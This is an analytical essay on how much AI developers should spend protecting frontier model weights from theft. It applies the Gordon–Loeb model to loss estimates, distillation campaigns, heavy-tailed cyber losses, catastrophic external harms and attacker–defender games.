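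Distillation gives rivals part of the benefit of theft. Much of the public evidence for it comes from an advisory that American agencies issued on September 8, 2026. The agencies wrote that six Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld identifies the firms as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3. DeepSeek prompted models to explain their reasoning step by step, because a model trained on such text learns methods as well as answers.

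CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' AI development. The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the U.S. government acted against Chinese firms.

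The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is legitimate than about whether it happens. Later reporting supports the view that it is widespread. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese entities using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The evidence that the Chinese government is involved is weaker. The agencies wrote that it was likely aware of the campaigns but, as SecureWorld points out, presented no direct evidence that it directed them.

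A developer's estimate of its loss depends on how much of a model's ability passes to the student model, not on the legal argument. Just Security says this is difficult to measure from outside. The agencies' account suggests that a lot of the ability passes on. But Chinese models remained months behind while their makers were distilling American ones, so distillation evidently does not replace having the weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

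Developers do seem to be getting better at limiting distillation attacks. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three Chinese firms that had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested by October that new methods had cut the data such campaigns collected by 90 to 99 percent.

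Better defences against distillation make a theft of the weights more costly to the developer. Suppose a rival would reduce the developer's profits by $5 billion if it had the weights, and by $2 billion if it could only distil the model. A theft then costs the developer an extra $3 billion. If better defences cut the damage from distillation to $0.4 billion, the developer is $1.6 billion better off, but a theft now costs it an extra $4.6 billion. If an attempted theft is certain and has a 30 percent chance of success, the Gordon–Loeb limit on spending to protect the weights rises from about $330 million to $510 million. A developer that makes distillation harder should therefore expect to spend more on protecting its weights, even before considering whether rivals will try harder to steal what they can no longer distil.

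### Unreleased models and models that do research

Distillation requires access to the model, so a rival can't distil a model that its developer keeps to itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans in August 2026 to release an internal model it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the strongest model it offered. Someone who stole a model like this would have something they couldn't buy from a competitor or match with an open model.

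Current revenue is a poor guide to the loss from the theft of an unreleased model, because the model has no customers yet. The damage would come from the thief selling it in competition with the developer's weaker released models, and from the loss of whatever the developer planned to build with it.

A developer may plan to use its models to build the next one. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. On that view, its best models do some of the work of a research staff, and a thief who copied them could use them for the same work.

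The developer's loss is limited mainly because an ordinary stolen model goes out of date when the developer replaces it. A model that speeds up AI research could remove that limit. The thief could use it to build a replacement too, so the developer's lead may stay short for several generations. The thief would still need computing power for experiments. If research depends more on chips than on ideas, a company with a fifth of the developer's chips would gain much less from the stolen model than the developer does.

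### Low, middle and high estimates

A hypothetical leading developer has $60 billion in annual revenue, a little below Anthropic's current rate, and earns $12 billion a year in extra profit from being ahead of its rivals. The $12 billion and the inputs below are illustrative guesses, informed by the evidence above where there is any. They include only the losses a theft would add to those from open models and distillation, and they ignore discounting.

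In the low case, an intelligence agency copies a released model and uses it quietly for its own work. The copy hardly reaches the market, so the developer loses 1 percent of its sales for the three months until it releases a successor. The developer earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. The investigation and repairs cost $100 million.

In the middle case, a foreign rival sells access to a stolen model for seven months, the average lag of Chinese models. The developer loses 5 percent of its sales to the rival and cuts prices by 2 percent for its remaining customers. For one year, it also loses a sixth of the extra $12 billion its later models would have earned. Regulators halt its sales for a week, legal and repair costs come to $400 million, and distrust reduces its sales by another 2 percent for a year.

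In the high case, a rival with large data centres steals an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. The stolen model competes for a year and takes 20 percent of the developer's sales, and the developer cuts its other prices by 10 percent. The developer is tied to long contracts for computing power, so each dollar of lost sales costs it 80 cents of profit. After that year, the rival's own new models wipe out the extra $12 billion for two years. Regulators halt sales for 30 days, legal and repair costs reach $2 billion, and distrust costs another 5 percent of sales for a year.

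| Part of the loss (in billions of dollars) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lost | 60 × 1% × 3/12 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 60 × 5% × 7/12 × 0.5 = 0.88 | 60 × 20% × 0.8 = 9.6 |
| Lower prices for the rest | 0 | 57 × 2% × 7/12 = 0.67 | 48 × 10% = 4.8 |
| Shorter lead for later models | 0 | 12 × 1/6 = 2.0 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Regulators, courts and repairs | 0.1 | 60 × 7/365 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.98 | 60 × 30/365 × 0.8 + 2 = 5.9 |
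| Lost trust | 0 | 60 × 2% × 0.5 = 0.6 | 60 × 5% × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| **Total** | **0.18** | **5.1** | **47** |

The high estimate is more than 250 times the low one. The example developer's $10 billion falls between the middle and high estimates, so it is a defensible guess for a serious theft, though not for every theft.

If a theft attempt were certain and had a 30 percent chance of success, the Gordon–Loeb limit would be $19 million in the low case, $565 million in the middle and $5.2 billion in the high. The best budget varies less. On the example developer's original curve, where each $200 million halves the risk, it is zero in the low case, $482 million in the middle and $1.12 billion in the high. Once spending is worthwhile on this curve, doubling the loss adds exactly $200 million to the best budget, which pays for one more halving, so an estimate of the loss that is off by a factor of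 two changes the budget by $200 million.

The size of the loss matters more on the curve that separates criminals from states. The best budget there is again zero in the low case, but about $220 million in the middle case and $1.7 billion in the high case. The budget jumps because halving the state's chance of success costs $1 billion, and spending against the state alone is worthwhile only if a theft would cost more than about $14.4 billion. A developer that puts its loss at $5 billion can reasonably buy protection against criminals and little else, while one that puts it at $47 billion has a purely commercial reason to defend itself against an intelligence agency.

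The estimate is most sensitive to the effect on later models. Raising this input alone from its middle to its high value increases the middle estimate from $5.1 billion to about $27 billion, while doing the same for any other part of the loss brings the total to no more than $14 billion. This input also has the least evidence behind it, because it depends on how much a stolen model would speed up the thief's own research and how many chips the thief could devote to that research.

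## Losses to others and losses without a clear limit

The high estimate of the developer's own loss, $47 billion, excludes nearly all the harm a thief could do to other people with the stolen AI model. The original Gordon–Loeb model excludes this harm too. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the loss from a breach is finite and below some very large number, *M*, and wrote that their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. They never gave a figure for *M*, so nobody can check whether the loss from stolen frontier weights would exceed it.

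Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because their model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average loss. That is reasonable for sums a firm can absorb. When a loss would be catastrophic, they argue, decision-makers would rather pay the expected loss for certain than run the risk. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion costs $100 million on average. A company worth $1 trillion might treat that risk as a $100 million cost, but a company worth $12 billion would probably pay much more than that to remove it.

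Lelarge's proof of the 37 percent limit works for any finite loss, whether it is a million dollars or the world's annual output. But it assumes that the average loss is finite and that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, and both assumptions are open to doubt once the loss includes harm to the public.

### Counting the harm to other people

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou extended the model in 2015 with William Lucyshyn, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* summarises the result. They split the loss into a private part, L_P, which the firm bears, and an external part, L_E, which falls on other organisations and individuals. The best spending for society as a whole then satisfies

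z ≤ (1/e)·v·(L_P + L_E).

The 2015 paper concludes that counting the external loss raises optimal spending by at most 37 percent of the expected external loss. This is the original limit applied to a larger loss.

That is true of the ceiling, but the best amount to spend can rise faster. On an exponential curve, another dollar of expected loss raises the best spending by 1/*x* dollars, where *x* is the number of dollars that the first dollar of security saves. This is more than 37 cents whenever *x* is below *e*. If each halving of the risk cost the example developer $1.5 billion instead of $200 million, its best spending would be $707 million. An external loss of $1 billion would then raise the expected loss by $300 million and the best spending by $206 million, or 69 percent of the increase in expected loss. Best spending would total $913 million, still only 28 percent of the whole expected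 loss, so the limit holds.

External losses matter much less at the example developer's usual cost of $200 million per halving of the risk. If a theft would also do $90 billion of damage to other people (another invented figure), the total loss rises tenfold to $100 billion and the expected loss rises to $30 billion. Optimal spending rises from $676 million to about $1.34 billion, which pays for only about three more halvings. Its share of the expected loss falls from 22.5 percent to 4.5 percent.

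The developer has no commercial reason to pay for those halvings. They cost $664 million and reduce everyone else's expected loss by $2.3 billion, but reduce the developer's own by only $260 million. *Investing in Cybersecurity* concludes that private firms need additional incentives to spend the amount that is best for society. Required levels of protection are one possible response.

The gap is much wider on the curve that separates criminals from states, where halving the state's chance of success costs $1 billion. The best spending rises from $299 million to $2.79 billion, which cuts the state's chance of stealing the weights from 8.1 percent to 1.4 percent. The larger budget is still only 9 percent of the expected loss.

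External losses can also decide whether a secure facility is worth building. Suppose ordinary measures did nothing against the state, but a facility with a $4.5 billion premium would cut its chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent. The facility would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $0.9 billion, so the developer would not build it, even though it would reduce expected losses for everyone, including the developer, by $9 billion. The premium is 150 percent of the developer's private expected loss but 15 percent of the total, so whether a security plan exceeds the Gordon–Loeb limit can depend on whose losses are counted.

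### When the average loss is infinite

So far we have assumed that each theft causes a fixed loss. But the damage could range from almost nothing to an enormous amount. The model uses the average loss, though some distributions of losses have no finite average.

The usual example is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(loss > x) = (θ/x)^α,

where θ (theta) is the smallest loss and α is the tail index (unrelated to the α in the breach-probability curves). If α is 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only about five times less likely. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about twice as much to the average as the step before it, and the total grows without limit. As Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, explain, a power law of this form has an infinite mean whenever α is 1 or less.

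If the expected loss is infinite, 37 percent of it is also infinite, so the Gordon–Loeb limit doesn't cap spending. The model also gives no basis for comparing budgets. Halving the chance of a loss whose average is infinite still leaves an infinite expected loss, so spending nothing and spending $10 billion have the same infinite total cost.

Chen and Wang illustrate the difficulty with the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle. A lottery pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n), for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards. Each prize adds one dollar to the average payout, so the average is infinite. A risk-neutral player should therefore pay any price for a ticket, but few people would pay more than $20.

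### The evidence on cyber losses

Whether cyber losses behave this way has been in dispute since *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) examined 956 thefts and leaks of personal records between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index was about the same for companies, universities, governments and medical organisations. With an index this low, the average breach size is infinite if breaches have no maximum size.

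Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different conclusion about the shape of the distribution. They tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches and could reject all except the log-normal, which allows very large breaches but has a finite mean. They also reported that the tail found by Maillart and Sornette is indistinguishable from the tail of their own log-normal. But the largest breaches, which determine whether the mean is finite, did not fit their curve exactly.

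Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found an even heavier tail, with an index that fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. But they also detected a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which makes the mean finite, and expected this maximum to grow by half within five years. In 2017 Yahoo announced that a single breach had affected 3 billion accounts, ten times the projected maximum, which shows that past data can be a poor guide to the worst case.

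These studies measure breaches in records, which have to be converted to dollars to set a budget. Edwards and colleagues cite a model in which the cost of a breach grows with the number of records raised to the power 0.7584, so doubling the records raises the cost by about 69 percent. Dividing the tail index for records by 0.7584 gives the index for costs. Maillart and Sornette's index of 0.7 becomes 0.92, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.05. That range includes 1, so the mean cost could be finite or infinite.

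Direct evidence on financial losses is no more settled. Chen and Wang cite two studies that put the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used a commercial database from Advisen and also concluded that losses have an infinite mean. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports a mean loss that is about 160 times the median and exceeds at least 90 percent of individual losses.

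By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite expected loss in more than 200,000 records of complaints to the French gendarmerie. The complaints came from individuals and companies in rural and suburban areas, so they may include few of the very large corporate losses that dominate other datasets.

The answer also depends on the method. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, could use only 3,792 of the more than 132,000 events in Advisen's data, because most lacked a dollar figure or details of the company. Their estimates of the tail index varied widely with the statistical technique and how many of the largest reported losses they removed as unreliable. The resulting insurance premiums ranged from affordable to so high that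 the risk was uninsurable.

The newest study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), looks at events that hit many organisations at once. It used an AI model to find more than 150 of them in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and took the number of victims as a rough measure of economic loss. A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted the data plausibly. A log-normal and a power law with a cut-off fitted slightly better, but the differences were too small to choose among the three.

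Henderson and colleagues find this reassuring because they expect a $200 billion loss about once every 206 years, and insurers could survive one as they have survived natural disasters of that size. But the same estimates look less reassuring as yearly averages. A $20 billion loss every 28 years averages $0.7 billion a year, a $200 billion loss every 206 years averages $1 billion, and a $2 trillion loss every 906 years averages $2.2 billion. The largest events, which are also the least certain, contribute the most, as always happens when the tail index is below 1.

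None of these datasets includes the theft of a frontier model, and past incidents of any kind may also be misleading because of who caused them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper about the financial system, points out that most attackers want money and so have little reason to destroy the systems they profit from. Data on these attackers, however many years it covers, is therefore weak evidence about attackers who want to do harm. If such an attacker has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years is the full loss from that catastrophe, however mild ordinary attacks are.

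### Putting a maximum on the loss

No real loss is infinite, since the world's wealth and population are finite. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better. They warn that imposing a maximum can give varying or even misleading results.

The example developer shows how much the choice of maximum matters. Suppose a theft does at least $1 billion of damage in total to the developer and everyone else. Assume the damage follows a power law with a tail index of 0.7, and count any loss above a chosen maximum as the maximum. As before, an attempt is certain and has a 30 percent chance of success.

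| Largest possible loss | Average loss from a theft | 37 percent ceiling | Best spending on the single curve | Best spending with separate curves for criminals and states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.70 billion | $0.31 billion |
| $1 trillion | $24 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.93 billion | $0.75 billion |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.14 billion | $1.81 billion |
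| $100 trillion | $103 billion | $11.4 billion | $1.35 billion | $2.84 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the maximum roughly doubles the average loss and the ceiling. The limit is correct in every row, but it mostly reflects a guess about the worst possible outcome, which can't be estimated from incident data. From the first row to the last, the best spending only doubles on the single curve but rises ninefold on the separate curves, because protection against a state is so expensive that only a very large loss justifies it.

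### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

The developer's own maximum loss is easier to find. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they have invested, so the private loss cannot exceed the company's net worth. Because this loss is always finite, a heavy tail cannot invalidate the 37 percent limit for a firm that considers only its own losses.

Others bear the harm beyond that point. Suppose courts made the developer pay for all the damage from a theft, and the damage followed the distribution in the table. A developer worth $100 billion would budget as in the first row, and one worth $1 trillion as in the second, because any disaster larger than the developer's worth would bankrupt it just the same. If the true maximum damage were $100 trillion, the best spending on the separate curves would be $2.84 billion, but even the trillion-dollar developer would spend only about $750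 million.

Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. A developer could pay less than its market value suggests, because much of that value consists of expected profits. A theft that ruined its business would also wipe out much of what it could pay the victims.

Compulsory insurance could cover some of the shortfall. But Dacorogna and colleagues say a risk is insurable only if its expected loss is finite, so an insurer would have to cap its payments, and other people would again bear the harm above the cap.

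### Does fear of a large loss raise spending?

Gordon and Loeb suggested in a footnote that it would be more realistic to assume a risk-averse firm when losses are immense, and that optimal spending would rise with risk aversion. They left the analysis to others. However, greater risk aversion does not always lead a firm to spend more on security.

In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1985), Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt distinguished spending that makes a loss smaller from spending that makes it less likely. Greater risk aversion raises the first kind, but it can raise or lower the second. Security for model weights is mostly the second kind. If a theft happens anyway, the developer has lost both the weights and the money it spent protecting them, so the worst outcome is worse than if it had spent nothing.

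Suppose a theft would cost $10 billion and a $1 billion measure would cut its chance from 90 percent to 80 percent. The measure reduces the expected loss from theft by exactly its price, so a risk-neutral developer is indifferent. Buying it replaces a 90 percent chance of losing $10 billion with an 80 percent chance of losing $11 billion and a 20 percent chance of losing $1 billion. That makes the result more variable and the worst case worse, so a risk-averse developer would probably refuse it. If the same measure cut the chance from 20 percent to 10 percent, it would make the result less variable, and a moderately risk-averse developer would probably buy it.

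The example developer is in the second position. Suppose it tries to minimise the average of e^(a × cost) instead of the average cost, where the cost includes both its spending and any loss, and *a* measures its risk aversion. This gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. On the exponential curve, the best spending then leaves a chance of theft equal to

S = a/[(k − a)(e^(aL) − 1)],

as long as *a* is smaller than *k*. When *a* is close to zero, this becomes the risk-neutral answer, 1/(kL), or 2.9 percent. A little risk aversion raises spending if the risk-neutral answer is below 50 percent and lowers it if the answer is above.

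An even chance of losing $1 billion costs $500 million on average. A developer that would pay $525 million to avoid that gamble should spend $994 million on security instead of $676 million. If it would pay $550 million, it should spend $1.39 billion, which is 46 percent of its expected loss. A risk-averse firm's best level of spending can therefore exceed the 37 percent limit even when the loss is finite and the curve is log-convex. This is probably the most important consequence of Gordon and Loeb excluding catastrophic losses.

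Extreme risk aversion has the opposite effect in this example. A developer that would pay about $810 million or more to avoid the same gamble should spend nothing on security. Spending would make the worst case worse, because the developer would lose the money as well as the weights, and this matters more to it than making that case less likely. Few companies are that risk-averse. A developer has a more realistic reason to spend less if it expects to lose its weights to a leading state whatever it does, as some of RAND's experts believed it would. Spending to improve its odds slightly would then add to the cost of the likely outcome.

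It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Investors who hold shares in many companies can treat one developer's bankruptcy as a modest loss, while the developer's managers could lose their careers. The public cannot diversify away the risk of a global catastrophe, so a government has a stronger reason to be risk-averse on the public's behalf than the developer has on its own behalf.

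### The case that a theft could be catastrophic

The example's $90 billion of external loss could come from a small chance of a much larger loss. If a catastrophe killed a million people, and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, the total would be $10 trillion. A 0.9 percent chance that a theft leads to this is an expected loss of $90 billion. Much of the disagreement about external losses is about how large that chance is.

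Those who think the loss to others is substantial point out that a developer's main safeguards work only while it controls the model. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for misuse and close accounts. A thief escapes the monitoring at once and can cheaply remove the refusals.

Anthropic acted on this concern in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection for the weights as a precaution. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it said it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not found that the model did so. The models worth stealing in late 2026 are much more capable.

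In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared advanced AI to nuclear and biological weapons technology and argued that states should keep the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. On this view, the loss from stolen weights resembles the loss from stolen weapons material, whose market price has little to do with the damage it could cause.

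If the harm came through disease, losses would again have a heavy tail, and a more serious one. Chen and Wang cite research in which the tail index of deaths in major pandemics is below 1. The size of the population limits the total, but the average would still depend mostly on the worst outcomes.

### The case that the added harm is small

The opposing case depends on what a thief could do without the stolen model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the relevant risk of publishing a model's weights is the *marginal* risk, meaning the harm beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. The same test applies to stolen weights, but Kapoor and colleagues found that research up to then was insufficient to measure marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

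*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early RAND experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with and without language models. The plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability. The experiment used models from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the models a thief could steal now.

The growth of open models is a better argument today. The Decoder reports that open-weight models now match frontier performance in cyber tasks, which suggests that a criminal can often download a model nearly as useful for hacking as one he might steal. This doesn't show that open models match the best closed ones in biology, and it doesn't apply to a model that its developer has judged too dangerous to release.

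In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned the strategy of keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. They argued that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, for example in better software security and in controls on the materials for biological weapons. A stolen model does less damage where such defences work. If they fail, open models may soon do the same damage without any theft.

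Some of the developer's private loss is another party's gain. When a rival uses a stolen model to offer lower prices, the developer's customers keep the money the developer loses. A full estimate of the external loss would subtract such gains, and the result could be negative for a model that poses little danger. A government might reasonably ignore a foreign thief's gains, but ignoring its own citizens' gains would be harder to justify.

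### How the two cases change the budget

Both sides can be right about different models. Suppose wide access to a model would add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If open models would match it in seven months, a thief who published its weights would bring that danger forward by seven months, causing an expected external loss of about $58 billion. If open models already match it, the added loss is close to zero. If its developer never intended to release it and rivals are years behind, the loss could be several hundred billion dollars.

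The harm from a theft depends as much on who steals the weights as on the model itself. A criminal group might sell the weights to anyone or leak them, while an intelligence agency would probably keep them secret and use them for espionage, cyberattacks or weapons research. The agency could still do enormous harm, particularly in a war, but it would not give every terrorist group access to the model.

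On the separate curves, if the $58 billion of external loss follows only from theft by criminals, the best spending rises from $299 million to about $430 million, because criminals are cheap to stop. If the loss follows only from theft by a state, the best spending is about $2.24 billion.

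## Attackers who respond to the defence

All the budgets so far assume that attackers ignore the developer's defences. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can spend money to lower its vulnerability but "cannot invest to reduce the threat", so the threat probability, *t*, stays fixed.

They present this as a simplification, arguing that a firm usually has more influence over its own vulnerability than over who attacks it. In a footnote, they allow an exception. If every employee with access to the information counts as a threat, the firm can reduce the threat by giving fewer people access. The exception matters for weights because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, cutting the number of authorised staff is one of RAND's priority measures.

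A developer that expects more attempts in a given year can raise *t* and recalculate, but the model cannot represent a threat that changes because of the security budget. Hausken (2006), in *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, criticised the whole literature of the time for treating the threat as "fixed and immutable". Gordon now accepts part of this point, writing in *Risk Matters* (2025) that firms become less attractive targets by investing in security, and that AI has substantially changed the game-theoretic side of cyber risk.

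The Gordon–Loeb model's assumption of a fixed threat fails for model weights because attackers put in more effort when the prize is larger, and here the prize is large. Gekker and colleagues describe weights as potentially worth billions commercially and as having strategic value to states. If a developer trains a much better model, a foreign intelligence service has reason to assign more people to stealing its weights, so the chance of theft rises even if the developer's security stays the same.

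Attackers may also respond to a strong defence by giving up, which economists call deterrence, or by going elsewhere, which they call displacement. Hausken illustrates displacement with the screening devices that American airports installed in January 1973, which made hijacking harder and encouraged terrorists to take hostages in other ways or to board at foreign airports. The companies that distil American models already adapt like this. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's September 2026 advisory on distillation, they switch automatically to another access route when a provider blocks one.

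Each dollar of security is less useful if the attacker responds by trying harder, and more useful if the attacker gives up. Either effect could be larger, so estimating the net effect requires a model that includes the attacker's response.

### Ebel and Mitra's attacker

Ebel and Mitra (2022) added an attacker to the Gordon–Loeb model in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. They presented a revised version in 2023 as *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*. They adapted the idea from a Cold War model of weapons deployment that originated at RAND around 1951.

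The defender moves first. Its spending sets *s*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, along a log-convex curve of the kind that guarantees the 37 percent limit when the threat is fixed. The attacker learns *s* and then decides how many attempts, *y*, to make. Each costs *c*, they succeed or fail independently, and the attacker gains *G* if at least one works. It therefore chooses *y* to maximise

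G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy.

The defender anticipates how the attacker will respond and picks the budget that minimises the sum of its spending and expected loss. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

If *s* is low enough, no number of attempts is worth the money. This happens when

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G).

If the prize is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, for example, the attacker gives up once each attempt has less than about a 9.5 percent chance of succeeding. Ten attempts would then cost as much as the prize and succeed less than once on average. Ebel and Mitra call the security spending needed to reach this point the Price of Deterrence.

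Up to a point, spending more on defence leads to more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, the defender stands to lose 10 units and the attacker to gain 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit and has a 75 percent chance of success if there is no defence. The attacker makes about 1.9 attempts if the defender spends nothing and about 3.7 if the defender spends 2.15 units. Beyond that, attempts fall as defence spending rises, and the attacker gives up when it reaches 6.88 units. The paper compares this to an arms race that ends when one side can no longer afford it.

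The defender's best choice is always to go "all in" and pay the Price of Deterrence, to spend "some" and accept that attacks will continue, or to spend "none". Small changes in the inputs can change which of the three is best. In a second example, the defender's loss and the attacker's prize are both $100,000, an attempt costs $10,000, and security follows one of Gordon and Loeb's exponential curves. As the initial vulnerability rises towards 0.8, the best budget climbs to about $94,000, then drops to zero just before 0.8. Under the original model, the best budget at that point would be about $26,000.

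Ebel and Mitra conclude that a rational, risk-neutral defender may spend up to the entire potential loss. They add in a footnote that the true ceiling is the expected loss *after* the attacker reacts, which can be very close to the potential loss. In the example, this ceiling is also about $94,000. A defender at the edge of the jump therefore spends almost exactly what it saves and would be nearly as well off spending nothing, much like the firms that face Willemson's extreme curves.

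The effect on the example developer is larger. Suppose an attacker values the developer's weights at $10 billion and each campaign to steal them costs $50 million (both figures are invented). With the developer's original best budget of $676 million, each attempt has a 2.9 percent chance of success. This attacker would make about 60 attempts, which raises the overall chance of theft to 83 percent.

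The first extra dollar of security now saves the developer only 58 cents, because the attacker responds by trying more often. A manager who judged security one dollar at a time would not spend it. But spending $1.18 billion would reduce each attempt's chance of success to 0.5 percent and end the attacks, removing an expected loss of about $9.9 billion.

That $1.18 billion is 39 percent of the developer's original $3 billion expected loss, slightly over the Gordon–Loeb limit, but only 12 percent of the expected loss once the attacker can try repeatedly. Anyone who applies the limit where attackers respond has to choose which expected loss to use. The second is the better choice because it is what the developer would expect to lose if it spent nothing more on security.

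Sixty campaigns against one company are unlikely to be independent. A failed campaign may alert the developer, which would then close the route the attacker used, and the attacker also learns from failures. The model probably exaggerates how far persistence alone can overcome a good defence, but it correctly includes a determined attacker's ability to try again.

### A contest over one set of weights

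A simpler game shows more clearly when a responding attacker breaks the 37 percent limit. It is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. The attacker spends *A* dollars on the attack, the developer spends *D* dollars on defence, and the chance of theft is

A/(A + D).

If both sides spend the same, theft has an even chance of success. If the developer spends three times as much as the attacker, the chance is one in four. The formula can be read as a race in which attacker and developer search for the same flaw, each at a speed proportional to its spending, and the fraction is the chance that the attacker finds it first. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that such a formula describes only the race, and that an equilibrium also requires each side's payoffs and choices. So let the weights be worth *V* to the attacker (unrelated to the vulnerability, *v*), and let their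 theft cost the developer *L*. The developer moves first, and the attacker sees *D* before choosing *A*.

The attacker maximises its expected prize minus its costs:

V·A/(A + D) − A.

It keeps spending until another dollar brings in exactly a dollar, which happens when VD/(A + D)² = 1. Its best effort is therefore

A = √(VD) − D,

as long as *D* is less than *V*. At *D* = *V* or more, the attack costs more than it is worth and the attacker does nothing. Putting this effort back into the formula gives the chance of theft that the developer really faces:

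1 − √(D/V).

The developer minimises L(1 − √(D/V)) + D. Another dollar of defence saves L/(2√(VD)), and setting this equal to 1 gives

D = L²/(4V).

This answer applies while *L* is below 2*V*. For a larger loss it would exceed *V*, but the developer spends only *V* because that already stops the attack. The results for a loss of $10 billion are as follows.

| Value of the weights to the attacker | Developer's best spending | Share of the loss | Attacker's spending | Chance of theft |
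|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | 2% | $0 | 0% |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 20% | $0 | 0% |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $0 | 0% |
| $10 billion | $2.5 billion | 25% | $2.5 billion | 50% |
| $40 billion | $0.6 billion | 6% | $4.4 billion | 87.5% |

With no defence, any attack succeeds, so the expected loss before spending is the full $10 billion and the limit is $3.7 billion. Spending exceeds the limit only when *L* is between about 1.47 and 2.72 times *V*, the value of the weights to the attacker. With *L* at $10 billion, that puts *V* between $3.7 billion and $6.8 billion. Spending stays within the limit when *V* is lower because the attacker is cheap to deter, and when *V* is higher because the attacker is so expensive to resist that the developer economises.

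So an attacker who responds to the defence makes the limit fail only when the two sides have fairly similar amounts at stake. A commercial rival could easily meet that condition, because it would gain much of what the developer loses in sales.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) reaches the same solution with a more detailed model, in which a developer and an attacker race to find a flaw in an AI system. The developer again spends nothing extra, some but not enough to deter the attacker, or enough to deter, depending on how much it costs to find a flaw. The developer can also deter attackers by repairing breaches faster, which shortens the time an exploit is useful. Faster repair does little to protect model weights, because the thief keeps the copy after the developer repairs the breach.

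Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender's total cost is convex in their model, so the best budget doesn't jump suddenly as it does in Ebel and Mitra's. Whether a developer should expect such jumps therefore depends on how attackers' effort affects their chance of success, and there is little evidence on this for model weights.

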